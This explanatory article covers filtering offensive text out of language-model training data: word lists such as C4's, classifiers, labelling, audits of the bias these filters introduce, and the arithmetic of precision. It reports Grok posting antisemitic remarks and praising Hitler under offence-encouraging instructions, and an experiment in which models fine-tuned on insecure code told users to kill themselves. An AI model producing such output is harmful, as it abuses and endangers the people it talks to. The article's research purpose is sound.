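# Filtering offensive content out of training data: whether it keeps a model from giving offensive outputs, and its practical limits

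## How training text shapes what a model says, and two ways to act on it

A large language model writes by predicting which piece of text comes next. It learns to do this from a corpus, a body of text that for current models runs to trillions of words, much of it from the web. The web contains insults, slurs and harassment, and models sometimes write the same. Developers can train the finished model to be polite or check its answers before users see them. They can also act earlier by filtering the training data, which means finding offensive text in the corpus and removing it before the model learns from it. A related method leaves the text in but marks it, so that the model learns which passages to avoid imitating. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes filtering out offensive text as the usual last step in cleaning a corpus, after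 developers have discarded low-quality pages and duplicates.

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". On July 12 Musk partly blamed the training data. In a post reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*, he wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with each request, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) had already quoted him in June on the "far too much garbage" in models trained on uncorrected data.

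xAI gave a different cause on the same day. Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, reported for CNN that the company blamed a system update, active for 16 hours, which had put faulty instructions into use. The programmer Simon Willison copied out the technical part of the statement. As Willison (2025) shows, xAI ran ablations, which means taking out parts of the instructions and watching what changes, and traced the posts to three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last asked it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Their combined effect, on xAI's account, was that Grok carried on whatever hate speech a thread already contained. Musk's own explanations had at first run along similar lines: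 PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* has Musk calling the chatbot "too compliant to user prompts" and blaming a fault in the system prompt.

The company's account has more evidence behind it, because the posts followed the update and xAI tested the instructions, whereas Musk offered no test of the data to support his remark about garbage. Yet none of the three passages mentions Jews or Hitler. An instruction to offend works only on a model that can already write offensive text, and Grok got that ability from its corpus, with some help from the threads it was answering. So the instructions may explain why the posts appeared that week, while the corpus may explain why the model could write them at all. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reached much the same view two days after the posts. Musk has since played down the data's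 role. Testifying in April 2026 in the lawsuit against Sam Altman over OpenAI, he said that AI systems would not necessarily absorb the values in racist or sexist training material, according to The Verge's *Mechahitler might be a bad look for the AI safety defender*.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter because they cannot inspect the corpus. The company, now SpaceXAI, publishes a short description of the data behind its later models. *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives the size as more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word), lists posts from X among the contents, and describes the data as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". The company uses keyword rules and automatic classifiers against illegal content. The summary gives no figure for how much text the filters removed.

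### Predicting the next token

Suppose a corpus contains ten sentences that begin "The referee was". Six continue with "fair", three with "late" and one with "pathetic". During training, the model takes the opening and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how bad the prediction was. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the loss. Developers repeat this step a few trillion times, according to Cooper's (2025) account of the Grok affair in *The American Prospect*.

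A model gets the lowest average loss on the ten sentences, about 0.90, by copying their proportions: 0.6 for "fair", 0.3 for "late" and 0.1 for "pathetic". A model that gives "pathetic" only 0.01, and splits the rest between the other two words in the same ratio, has a loss of about 1.04. Training would therefore push the probability of "pathetic" back up towards 0.1. The procedure doesn't distinguish rude continuations from polite ones, and makes a continuation rare in the output only if it is rare in the training text.

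Even an insult that a model rarely writes can matter, because it is likely to appear over many attempts. A model that writes "pathetic" one time in ten has a 93% chance of writing it at least once in 25 attempts. The rate also depends on the preceding text. The insult is unlikely after a page of match reports but may be the most likely next word after a page of angry forum posts, which is one reason an instruction to match the tone of a thread was dangerous.

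This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. In post-training, developers then use example conversations and human ratings to turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. Much of a commercial chatbot's politeness comes from this later stage. The AI researcher Andreas Schou told Cooper that post-training works like a series of gates, in that the model does most of the computation towards an offensive answer and then stops. This is one researcher's analogy, not a measurement, but it explains why changing the training text is appealing, since post-training would have less to suppress if the base model had never learned to give offensive answers.

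### Removing the text, or labelling it

Developers who choose removal delete the tenth sentence. The model's best predictions from the remaining nine then give "fair" a probability of two thirds and "late" one third. Developers who choose labelling keep all ten sentences and put a marker in front of each to show whether it is polite or rude. The model learns a separate set of probabilities for each marker, and when people use it, the developers start every output with the polite marker.

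| Next word | Full corpus | Insult removed | Labelled, after the polite marker | Labelled, after the rude marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fair | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| late | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| pathetic | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

In this toy case, both methods give the same polite output, but only labelling teaches the model to associate the insult with the rude marker. With removal, the model is never trained on the insult in this position.

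The proposal depends on four assumptions: that offensive outputs come from offensive training data, that labels can identify that data, that acting on it has few drawbacks, and that a model will not produce what was not in its training data.

The link between training data and outputs is usually as obvious as in the referee example, but there are exceptions. Cooper describes an experiment in which researchers trained existing models to write insecure computer code, which contains no insults, and the models began to praise Hitler and tell users to kill themselves. Cooper thinks the extra training activated a cluster of antisocial associations that the models had formed earlier. If so, offensive text in the original corpus was still a cause, but searching the later training data for offensive text would have found nothing to remove.

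Nobody can read trillions of words, so the labels have to come from a classifier, a program that assigns them automatically. Classifiers make mistakes, so a filter that relies on one will delete some inoffensive pages and keep some offensive ones.

Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the organisation Humane Intelligence and once worked at Twitter, told Axios that changing a model's training data to suit the owner's goals would be "fairly expensive". Cooper adds that a model built from scratch on a politically hand-picked corpus would be weaker than its rivals because it would have much less to learn from. This objection applies strongly to a corpus cut down to one political outlook, but much less to a filter that removes a few percent of pages. Filtering also has narrower drawbacks that are better documented. Wang and colleagues cite findings that filtered models become worse at recognising offensive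 text, and that filters remove text in dialect and mentions of minority groups.

The assumption about unseen text is the weakest of the four. In the table, removal brings the probability of "pathetic" to zero only because the corpus is ten sentences long. A real corpus contains the word in thousands of other places ("a pathetic attempt", "the goalkeeping was pathetic"), and a model that has learned English can apply it to a new subject. Users can also put offensive material in the prompt. Labelling depends less on this assumption, because the model has already seen the text. It depends instead on the polite marker still keeping the output polite when a user's prompt encourages offensive replies.

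### Scoring offensiveness

Testing any of this requires a definition of offensive text and a way to count it. Most researchers in the field call offensive text "toxic" and use the definition from Perspective, a scoring service run by Google's Jigsaw unit, which defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Because this definition concerns manner and effect, it can exclude a calm argument for a hateful policy and include swearing between friends.

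Perspective is a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia, *The New York Times* and other news sites. It gives text a score between 0 and 1, calibrated as a probability, so about 70% of comments that score 0.7 should be offensive. Users pick a threshold, usually 0.5, and treat everything above it as offensive.

Precision and recall measure how well such a decision rule works. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are offensive, and recall is the share of offensive documents that are flagged. For example, if 40 of 1,000 documents are offensive and a classifier flags 50, including 30 of the offensive ones, its precision is 30 out of 50, or 60%, and its recall is 30 out of 40, or 75%. The other 20 flagged documents are false positives. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall.

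In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues built the test that most later experiments use. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, with equal numbers from each quarter of the Perspective scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. The prompts averaged about 12 tokens. A model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scored them.

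The researchers computed two measures from the scores. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or higher. Both are designed to capture the worst case. If 24 continuations score 0.1 and one scores 0.8, the average is only 0.13, but the maximum is 0.8 and the prompt counts toward the toxicity probability.

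GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48 on inoffensive prompts. On offensive prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 0.88. If every prompt carried the same risk, about one offensive continuation in 40 would be enough to produce a toxicity probability of 0.48, so the figure doesn't mean that half of what GPT-2 wrote was abusive. Some of the prompts that led to the worst outputs were innocent, such as sentences that broke off after "full of", for which the training text contains an obvious, rude ending.

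Gehman and colleagues then scored GPT-2's training corpus, about eight million web documents that Reddit users had linked to. About 340,000 of them, or 4.3%, scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive Reddit forums. The rate in an open imitation of the corpus was 2.1%. At least 40,000 of GPT-2's training documents had also been linked on r/The_Donald, which Reddit had quarantined, and at least 4,000 on r/WhiteRights, which Reddit had banned. GPT-1, an earlier model trained on books, had a higher toxicity probability than GPT-2 on inoffensive prompts, 0.60, and the researchers attributed this to offensive language in those books.

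These figures depend on Perspective's accuracy. When three of the researchers judged texts by hand, they agreed with it 88% of the time on 100 web documents and 80% of the time on 100 texts by GPT-2. Perspective also gives too high a score to African American English and to harmless sentences that mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". A filter based on Perspective will delete such text, and the deletion will then look like an improvement on a test based on Perspective. Researchers will soon need another tool anyway. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and offers no support for moving to a replacement. New users could apply only until February 2026.

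Gehman and colleagues also ran an early trial of both versions of the proposal. They continued GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 extra web documents. One copy of the model received only inoffensive documents, and another received only offensive ones. A third received a mixture, with each document marked as offensive or inoffensive, and the researchers then put the inoffensive marker in front of all of that copy's prompts. The table gives the probability that at least one of 25 generated texts is offensive.

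| Version of GPT-2 | No prompt | Inoffensive prompt | Offensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| More training on inoffensive text | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| More training on offensive text | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| More training with markers | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.84 |

The second and third rows are good evidence that training data shapes outputs, because the procedure was the same and only the text differed. But the copy trained further on inoffensive text still wrote something offensive for nearly a quarter of the inoffensive prompts and more than half of the offensive ones. The markers had very little effect. Both results are limited because GPT-2 had already been trained on its whole corpus, including the offensive 4.3% and without markers, before the trial began. The researchers asked whether further training can ever fully remove the effects of such text. A fair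 trial of either method has to filter or label the corpus before pretraining.

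## A list of forbidden words: the C4 filter

The simplest way to filter a corpus before pretraining is to delete every page that contains a word from a list of offensive words. Google researchers did this when they built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, to train a model called T5 (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*). They started from one month of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and discarded pages with fewer than five sentences and pages containing a curly bracket, which usually means computer code. They also removed any page containing even one word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". They grouped offensive language with placeholder text and source code as material unlikely to help with tasks such as translation and summarisation, so their aim was more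 to make the corpus useful than to make the model polite.

The list came from the stock-photo company Shutterstock, which used it to keep words out of its search suggestions and recommendations (*Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, 2012). The company chose entries by asking "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" and admitted that the answers were subjective. That test makes sense for search suggestions, where leaving out a harmless word hardly matters. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, counted about 400 English entries, nearly all of them about sex, with a handful of racial slurs and white-supremacist terms.

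The rule makes mistakes in both directions. The sentences below are invented, but the words in the second column are on the list.

| Sentence on a page | Listed word | Offensive? | What happens to the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| These tablets can lower your sex drive. | sex | No | Removed |
| The court found discrimination on grounds of sex. | sex | No | Removed |
| The museum has bought a nude by Modigliani. | nude | No | Removed |
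| Vandals had painted a swastika on the synagogue. | swastika | No | Removed |
| People like you should have been drowned at birth. | none | Yes | Kept |

Philosophers of language distinguish using a word from mentioning it. Someone who shouts a slur at a neighbour uses it, while a newspaper that apologises for printing the slur only mentions it. A search for a string of letters finds both. An essay in Startwords, a journal published at Princeton, points out that C4 therefore lost direct criticism of the listed words along with the abuse. That loss matters because a model could learn from such criticism that a word is insulting, and why.

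The filter also removes text in which people use reclaimed words positively about themselves. Bender and colleagues give the example of "twink", a listed word that is common in online spaces built by gay men and other LGBTQ people. How offensive a word is can also depend on who says it, which a list can't record.

### What the list removed

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with every rule except the word list and compared the two versions. The list reduced the corpus from 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens to 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. It removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens.

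The two percentages differ because the removed documents were long, averaging around 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that were kept. A rule that removes a page for a single listed word is more likely to remove long pages. Suppose one word in 10,000 is on the list and these words are scattered at random. A page of 400 words then has a 4% chance of removal, a page of 1,400 words has a 13% chance, and a novel of 100,000 words is almost certain to be removed. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019) describes a gentler approach to a corpus of old books, in which the researchers replaced each discriminatory word with a marker and kept the rest of the text.

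Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the rest consisted of hate speech, but others covered medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. A large part of what the list removed was therefore neither pornography nor abuse.

Of 22 kinds of identity term, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to get a document removed. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several of the removed documents discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sample was roughly the kind of material Shutterstock had in mind.

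The losses also varied by dialect. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in white-aligned English. Part of this gap could be an artefact, because an automatic tool trained on tweets assigned the dialects, and swearing may have influenced its choices. The list also doesn't explain why African American English makes up only 0.07% of the finished C4 corpus. Common Crawl and the other rules had already left very little before the list was applied, about 0.11% when estimated from the removal rates.

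Word lists also miss some offensive text. Dodge and colleagues note that people can express hatred or lewdness through innuendo, without any listed word. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, found a significant amount of hate speech and sexually explicit text in Common Crawl even after filtering. Removing a word from the corpus also doesn't prevent a model from using it. Google built T5's vocabulary of tokens from the filtered English text, so there is no token for "sex", but the model can still read and write the word as "s" followed by "ex". Dodge and colleagues advised against using word lists to filter web text at all.

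### Counting words and blocking addresses

Some developers have kept the list but relaxed the rule. *WebCode2M* (2024), a collection of web pages for training models to write page code, excludes a page only if it contains more than 20 listed words. Its developers reasoned that an ordinary page may contain a few such words but a pornographic site contains many, and they checked different limits by hand on the first batch of data. This keeps pages such as medical leaflets and court reports. But because the limit is a count rather than a proportion, the filter is still more likely to remove long pages, and it keeps a short page with 20 slurs.

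Another approach is to block whole sites instead of filtering pages by their words. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes OSCAR, a web corpus whose adult-content filter is based on a list of about 3.7 million addresses. Schools use the same list to control internet access, and its maintainer updates it two or three times a week. An address list doesn't block a health service's page on contraception, because nobody classes the health service as an adult site. But it works poorly against insults, which are spread across comment sections and forums that also contain a lot of ordinary conversation. Blocking all of these would remove most of the informal writing on the web.

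### Fifty-five reports and seven filters

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reviews 55 technical reports on English-language models and identifies eight types of method that developers use to deal with harmful text. Some developers take text only from sources they trust, such as Wikipedia, or from pages that Reddit users have recommended. Others use quality filters, which keep pages that resemble a trusted source. The remaining methods are word lists and similar rules, classifiers for offensive text, blocked web addresses, human reviewers, and internal safety policies.

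Despite the attention paid to C4, word lists are uncommon in the survey, which places only three entries under rules of this kind: C4 itself and the models Falcon and Gemma. Ten others, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, are listed as "not mentioned", so their developers may or may not have filtered for harm.

The researchers then tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 English documents. They searched the samples for the names of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and grouped those people by gender and by Western or "post-colonial" origin. The "post-colonial" group includes ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. Each sample contained an average of 128,000 mentions of these people. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter would delete.

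| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list (slurs) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| FastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Quality filter, modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
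| Quality filter, modelled on Reddit links | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

In this test, the word lists and classifiers deleted individual sentences. C4's rule deletes the whole page, so the first row understates that rule's effect.

Every word list and classifier removed at least as large a share of the mentions of women as of men of the same origin, and the Shutterstock list removed nearly twice as large a share. The reason seems to be pornography, since among Western women the filters removed pornographic actors more often than any other occupation, even though it is not one of the most common occupations in the unfiltered samples. Stranisci and Hardmeier concede that removing such text is not necessarily bad, though it leaves fewer mentions of women in the corpus. The results for origin are less consistent. The Shutterstock list removed a smaller share of the mentions of post-colonial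 men than of Western men, while the Hatebase list removed a larger share.

The most frequent matches explain some of the errors. The top five for the Shutterstock list were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Since every sentence in the test named a person, many of the matches for "dick" were probably men called Dick. The top five for Hatebase, which is meant to catch racist and misogynist language, included "married to" and "of white".

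Quality filters deleted far more text, but they were more likely to keep a harmful sentence than an average one. The filter modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of those that another filter had flagged as harmful. The one modelled on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. A developer who filters only for quality may therefore end up with a slightly higher proportion of offensive text than before.

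### The 2026 audit

A follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), compared filters with guardrails, which are classifiers that check a user's request or a model's answer while the model is in use. It tested two word lists, two classifier filters and three guardrails on Common Crawl sentences that mention a gender or a region of origin. At least one filter flagged 72,659 of the sentences. Among these, the Shutterstock list flagged 77% of sentences about transgender people and 49% of those about cisgender people (people who are not transgender). All three guardrails also flagged sentences about transgender people more often. The Hatebase list flagged them less often, 3.5% against 5.7%, because it contains no slurs aimed at transgender people.

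Of the sentences about Central Americans that at least one filter flagged, the Shutterstock list flagged 99%. This rate doesn't measure how much of all writing about Central Americans a developer would lose by using the list.

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and considered the harm of keeping or removing each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept came from a review that described a character with a reclaimed word for a lesbian and compared another to the activist Sylvia Rivera. These percentages are not error rates for the web as a whole, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. There were also only two readers, who agreed with each other just 85% of the time. Still, readers would be unlikely to reject nearly nine in ten of a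 high-precision filter's decisions unless the sample was very unusual.

The audit also checked 257,210 sentences that none of the filters had flagged. One guardrail marked 2,948 of them, or about 1%, as toxic or demeaning to a group, though some of those will be mistakes. The guardrails agreed more closely with the Shutterstock list than with the other three filters, but the list isn't necessarily more accurate. The students often overruled the guardrails, so the list and the guardrails may share the same errors.

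### What developers report now

Stranisci and Hardmeier found that reports on filtering have become less specific over time. Google released C4 with its rules, so outsiders could rebuild it, but most developers now publish neither their filtering scripts nor the results. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) mentions "careful input data pre-processing" and the removal of personal information and "other sensitive data", but names no method in that passage. The public summary for Grok 4.5 gives slightly more detail, mentioning keyword rules and classifiers.

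The AI company Reflection published the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) on a model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection reports that it filtered out harmful content and personal data before pretraining, but it spends less than one of the report's roughly 150 pages on this filter. It describes its quality filtering in much more detail, and that description is also relevant to word lists. Reflection found that a standard set of web-filtering rules, which concern a page's form rather than its offensiveness, would have deleted 80–88% of the tokens in the mathematical, scientific and programming pages it had selected. It therefore sorted pages by subject first and set separate rules for each subject. To test its quality classifier, it also picked out difficult cases by hand, including well-written pages on taboo subjects, the kind of page on which C4's rule fails.

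Smaller projects still use strict lists, and some publish them. *Fietje* (2024), which presents a Dutch model, dropped every document containing a listed word, including "zak", an insult that is also the ordinary word for a bag. The developer accepted such losses because the project was further training an existing model, which needs less text than training one from scratch. The developer planned to add automatic classification later.

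### The case for a word list

The case for word lists is that they take little compute, are transparent and are easy to reproduce. But none of these audits compared a model trained with the list to one trained without it, so they measure the list's drawbacks but not whether it makes a model's outputs less offensive.

Searching a page for 400 words takes very little computing, and the amount of text lost may not matter much. Reflection discarded about 86% of its English web text after removing duplicates, and then repeated some of what remained. A developer with that much to choose from can spare a fifth of its tokens. But the losses are concentrated in certain subjects. If the filter deletes every page with the word "sex", collecting more pages will not bring back advice on sexual health, because the filter will delete those too.

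Transparency is the best argument of the three. Dodge and colleagues could audit C4 only because Google had published its rules, and anyone who objects to an entry can point to it. But no one would have expected from the list alone that pages on infant care would be lost. Discovering that took an analysis of 100,000 removed documents, and outsiders can't do the same for most developers' filters because the removed documents are kept private.

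A list also gives the same result every time, and nobody can switch it off, as Google will do with Perspective at the end of December 2026. But it goes out of date. A successor, *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*, reports that nobody maintains the Shutterstock list any more. The new list merges many older ones into more than 50,000 words in 75 languages, and its compilers are still asking native speakers to check it. Under C4's rule, each added word would catch some more abuse but also delete every harmless page that contains it. A long list does less damage if it only selects pages for a classifier or a person to judge, although it would still miss insults made of ordinary words.

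## How precise labels must be, and what labelling a large corpus costs

A classifier can take a whole sentence or page into account, so it can catch an insult made of ordinary words and keep a museum's page about a nude. It still flags some harmless text by mistake, and because offensive text is rare, even a low rate of such mistakes can mean that most of what a filter removes is harmless.

Suppose a corpus contains one billion documents and 1% of them are offensive, which makes 10 million offensive documents and 990 million harmless ones. A filter with 90% recall removes 9 million of the offensive documents and misses 1 million. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also removes 5% of the harmless documents, or 49.5 million. Only about 15% of the 58.5 million documents it removes are offensive.

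| Recall | False-positive rate | Offensive documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Precision | Offensive documents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 9 million | 49.5 million | 15% | 1 million |
| 90% | 0.5% | 9 million | 4.95 million | 65% | 1 million |
| 99% | 20% | 9.9 million | 198 million | 5% | 100,000 |

The filter in the second row makes a tenth as many false positives, which keeps nearly 45 million more harmless documents in the corpus, but it misses the same million offensive ones. If a developer lowered the threshold to catch more, as in the third row, the filter might leave only 100,000 offensive documents but remove a fifth of the harmless ones. When offensive text is rare, the false-positive rate determines how much harmless text a developer loses, and recall determines how much offensive text stays.

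Precision follows from three numbers. If p is the share of documents that are offensive, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

If 1% of documents are offensive, a filter with 90% recall needs a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, or one mistake per thousand harmless documents, to reach 90% precision.

A precision of 15% is less harmful than it sounds if the developer is deleting text. The first filter deletes just under 6% of the corpus and reduces the offensive share of the remainder from 1% to about 0.1%. A developer with plenty of text could accept that loss if the false positives were a random sample of harmless pages, but in practice they are not. Labelling loses no text, but 85% of the documents marked as offensive are harmless, which weakens the association the model learns between the marker and offensive text. The polite marker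 is hardly affected, because only about one in a thousand of the documents that carry it is offensive.

The 1% is an assumption, and the real share depends on how offensive content is defined. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort three million web pages from three corpora, and classed 2.1% to 4.1% of the pages from each corpus as toxic. Pages promoting hate or violence made up only 0.2% to 0.3%. If a developer wanted to remove only those pages, and they made up 0.2% of the corpus, the first filter would have a precision of 3.5%, deleting about 28 harmless pages for every hateful one.

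### Where the errors come from

Classifiers learn from labelled examples, and the people who label them often disagree or don't know what to answer. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes a worker who had to label a story in which a character is raped but later appears to consent. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence. The records Perrigo saw contain no reply. Without one, any label she chose would have been a guess, and a classifier trained on it would have learned that guess as if it were correct.

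Experienced labellers disagree less, but they still disagree. Mendu and colleagues had two specialists, each with more than five years of experience with harmful content, label 491 web pages independently. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Mendu and colleagues call this high, though it is slightly below the 0.8 that many researchers want before they rely on labels. When two careful readers label a page differently, a classifier cannot match both, so some of its measured error will remain however much it improves.

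Some disagreement is systematic. Maarten Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that common hate-speech datasets linked features of African American English with offensiveness. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect as offensive. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The text was the same, so at least part of the problem came from the annotators and what they had been told. The same review also covers Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, who trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets that year and found the bias in all of them.

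Annotators' beliefs also affect their labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a later study by Sap and colleagues, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way. The paper suggests that some of them treated any sign of Black identity as racially charged, and that people unfamiliar with the dialect may have read reclaimed words as obscene. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, annotators' race made no difference to their ratings of the dialect. Hiring a more racially diverse team might therefore not solve the problem, but telling annotators more about the dialect might help.

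A classifier can pick up this bias because training rewards it for matching the labels. If annotators have marked text in a dialect as offensive too often, the dialect's spellings and grammar help predict the label. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) says that classifiers tend to amplify the association. It describes adversarial training in which the classifier learns to detect offensive text while a second objective penalises it for relying on signs of the dialect. This substantially lowered the false-positive rate for African American English and barely affected performance on hate speech, so developers can correct some of the bias even when they can't replace the old labels.

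Such a bias can barely change a filter's overall scores. Suppose 5 million of the harmless documents in the invented corpus are in African American English, and the filter flags 10% of them instead of 5%. It then deletes 500,000 of them rather than 250,000, but its overall precision stays at about 15%. To find the bias, a developer has to measure the false-positive rate for each dialect separately.

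Missing context also causes labelling errors. A reply such as "you would say that" may be friendly or contemptuous depending on the comment before it, and a slur in a court report is quoted as evidence. Mendu and colleagues argue that most moderation tools work poorly on long web pages because they are built for single sentences. To test Perspective on whole pages, they split each page into 500-character pieces and kept the highest score. One offensive quotation could therefore get an entire article labelled toxic, yet Perspective missed nearly half of the toxic pages, with a recall of 0.51 and a precision of 0.80.

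### Discussing harm and promoting it

Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft tried to reduce these errors by sorting pages into three classes instead of just offensive and inoffensive. "Safe" pages have nothing to do with a harmful subject. "Topical" pages discuss one neutrally or critically, as an encyclopedia article on riots does, and "toxic" pages promote the harm. A filter can then delete the toxic pages and keep the topical ones. The scheme covers hate and violence, ideological harm (which includes conspiracy theories and health misinformation), sexual content, illegal activities and self-harm. Some of this falls outside Perspective's definition of offensive language, but the scheme has no category for ordinary rudeness, which Perspective includes.

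The researchers wrote detailed instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared its labels with those of the two specialists. They then had GPT-4o label three million pages, and used about 250,000 of these to train HarmFormer, a classifier with 149 million parameters that reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. The table shows how well each model found toxic pages, with GPT-4o scored against the specialists' labels and HarmFormer against GPT-4o's.

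| Kind of harm | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall | HarmFormer precision | HarmFormer recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Ideological harm | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Self-harm | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Any of these | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

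Pornography is fairly easy to recognise and makes up over half of the toxic pages in Common Crawl, which helps explain the good results in the bottom row. In hate and violence, the category closest to offensive language, HarmFormer missed more than half of the pages that GPT-4o had flagged. Most of its false positives were pages that reported a hateful statement or a violent event without endorsing it. GPT-4o made the same mistake, so HarmFormer's training labels were already wrong. Adding a class for discussion was not enough for either model to distinguish using a slur from mentioning it.

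HarmFormer's precision would also be lower on the open web. Mendu and colleagues left out most of the safe pages when they assembled its training and test data, so toxic pages were far more common in the test than online. They don't give the proportion of toxic pages, but if it was one in three, the scores in the bottom row imply a false-positive rate of about 5.5%. On Common Crawl, where 4.1% of pages were toxic, precision would then fall from 88% to about 39%. The true figure may be higher, because leaving out safe pages also made the difficult news reports more common in the test than on the web.

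A second test, on 1,680 short texts published by OpenAI, gives a clearer view of the false positives. Of these texts, 522 were harmful. HarmFormer scored 0.73 on F1, a common measure that is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, while Perspective scored 0.66. HarmFormer's recall was also higher, at 0.84 against 0.55. But these results imply that HarmFormer flagged about 21% of the harmless texts and Perspective only about 5%. Both rates would probably be lower on random web pages, most of which are not borderline cases. Still, a developer who chose the classifier with the better F1 could delete several times as much harmless text.

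Accuracy also depends on the labelling model. With the same instructions, recall on the specialists' pages was 0.79 for GPT-4o, 0.55 for Gemini 2 Flash and 0.23 for Gemma 2 27B. The researchers had tuned the instructions for GPT-4o, so the comparison is unfair to the other two models. But it shows that a developer can't assume published instructions will work as accurately on a cheaper model.

### Labelling documents or tokens

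Filtering can discard harmless text even when the labels are correct, if each label covers too much. When one commenter on a long forum page is abusive, a document-level filter must either delete the whole discussion or keep the abuse. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether labelling individual tokens works better. They used medicine, rather than offensive language, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to train models that knew little about medicine but still understood biology.

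Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents in a corpus of educational web pages, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so the filter removed about as much unrelated text as medical text. It also missed a lot of medical text, since about 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token.

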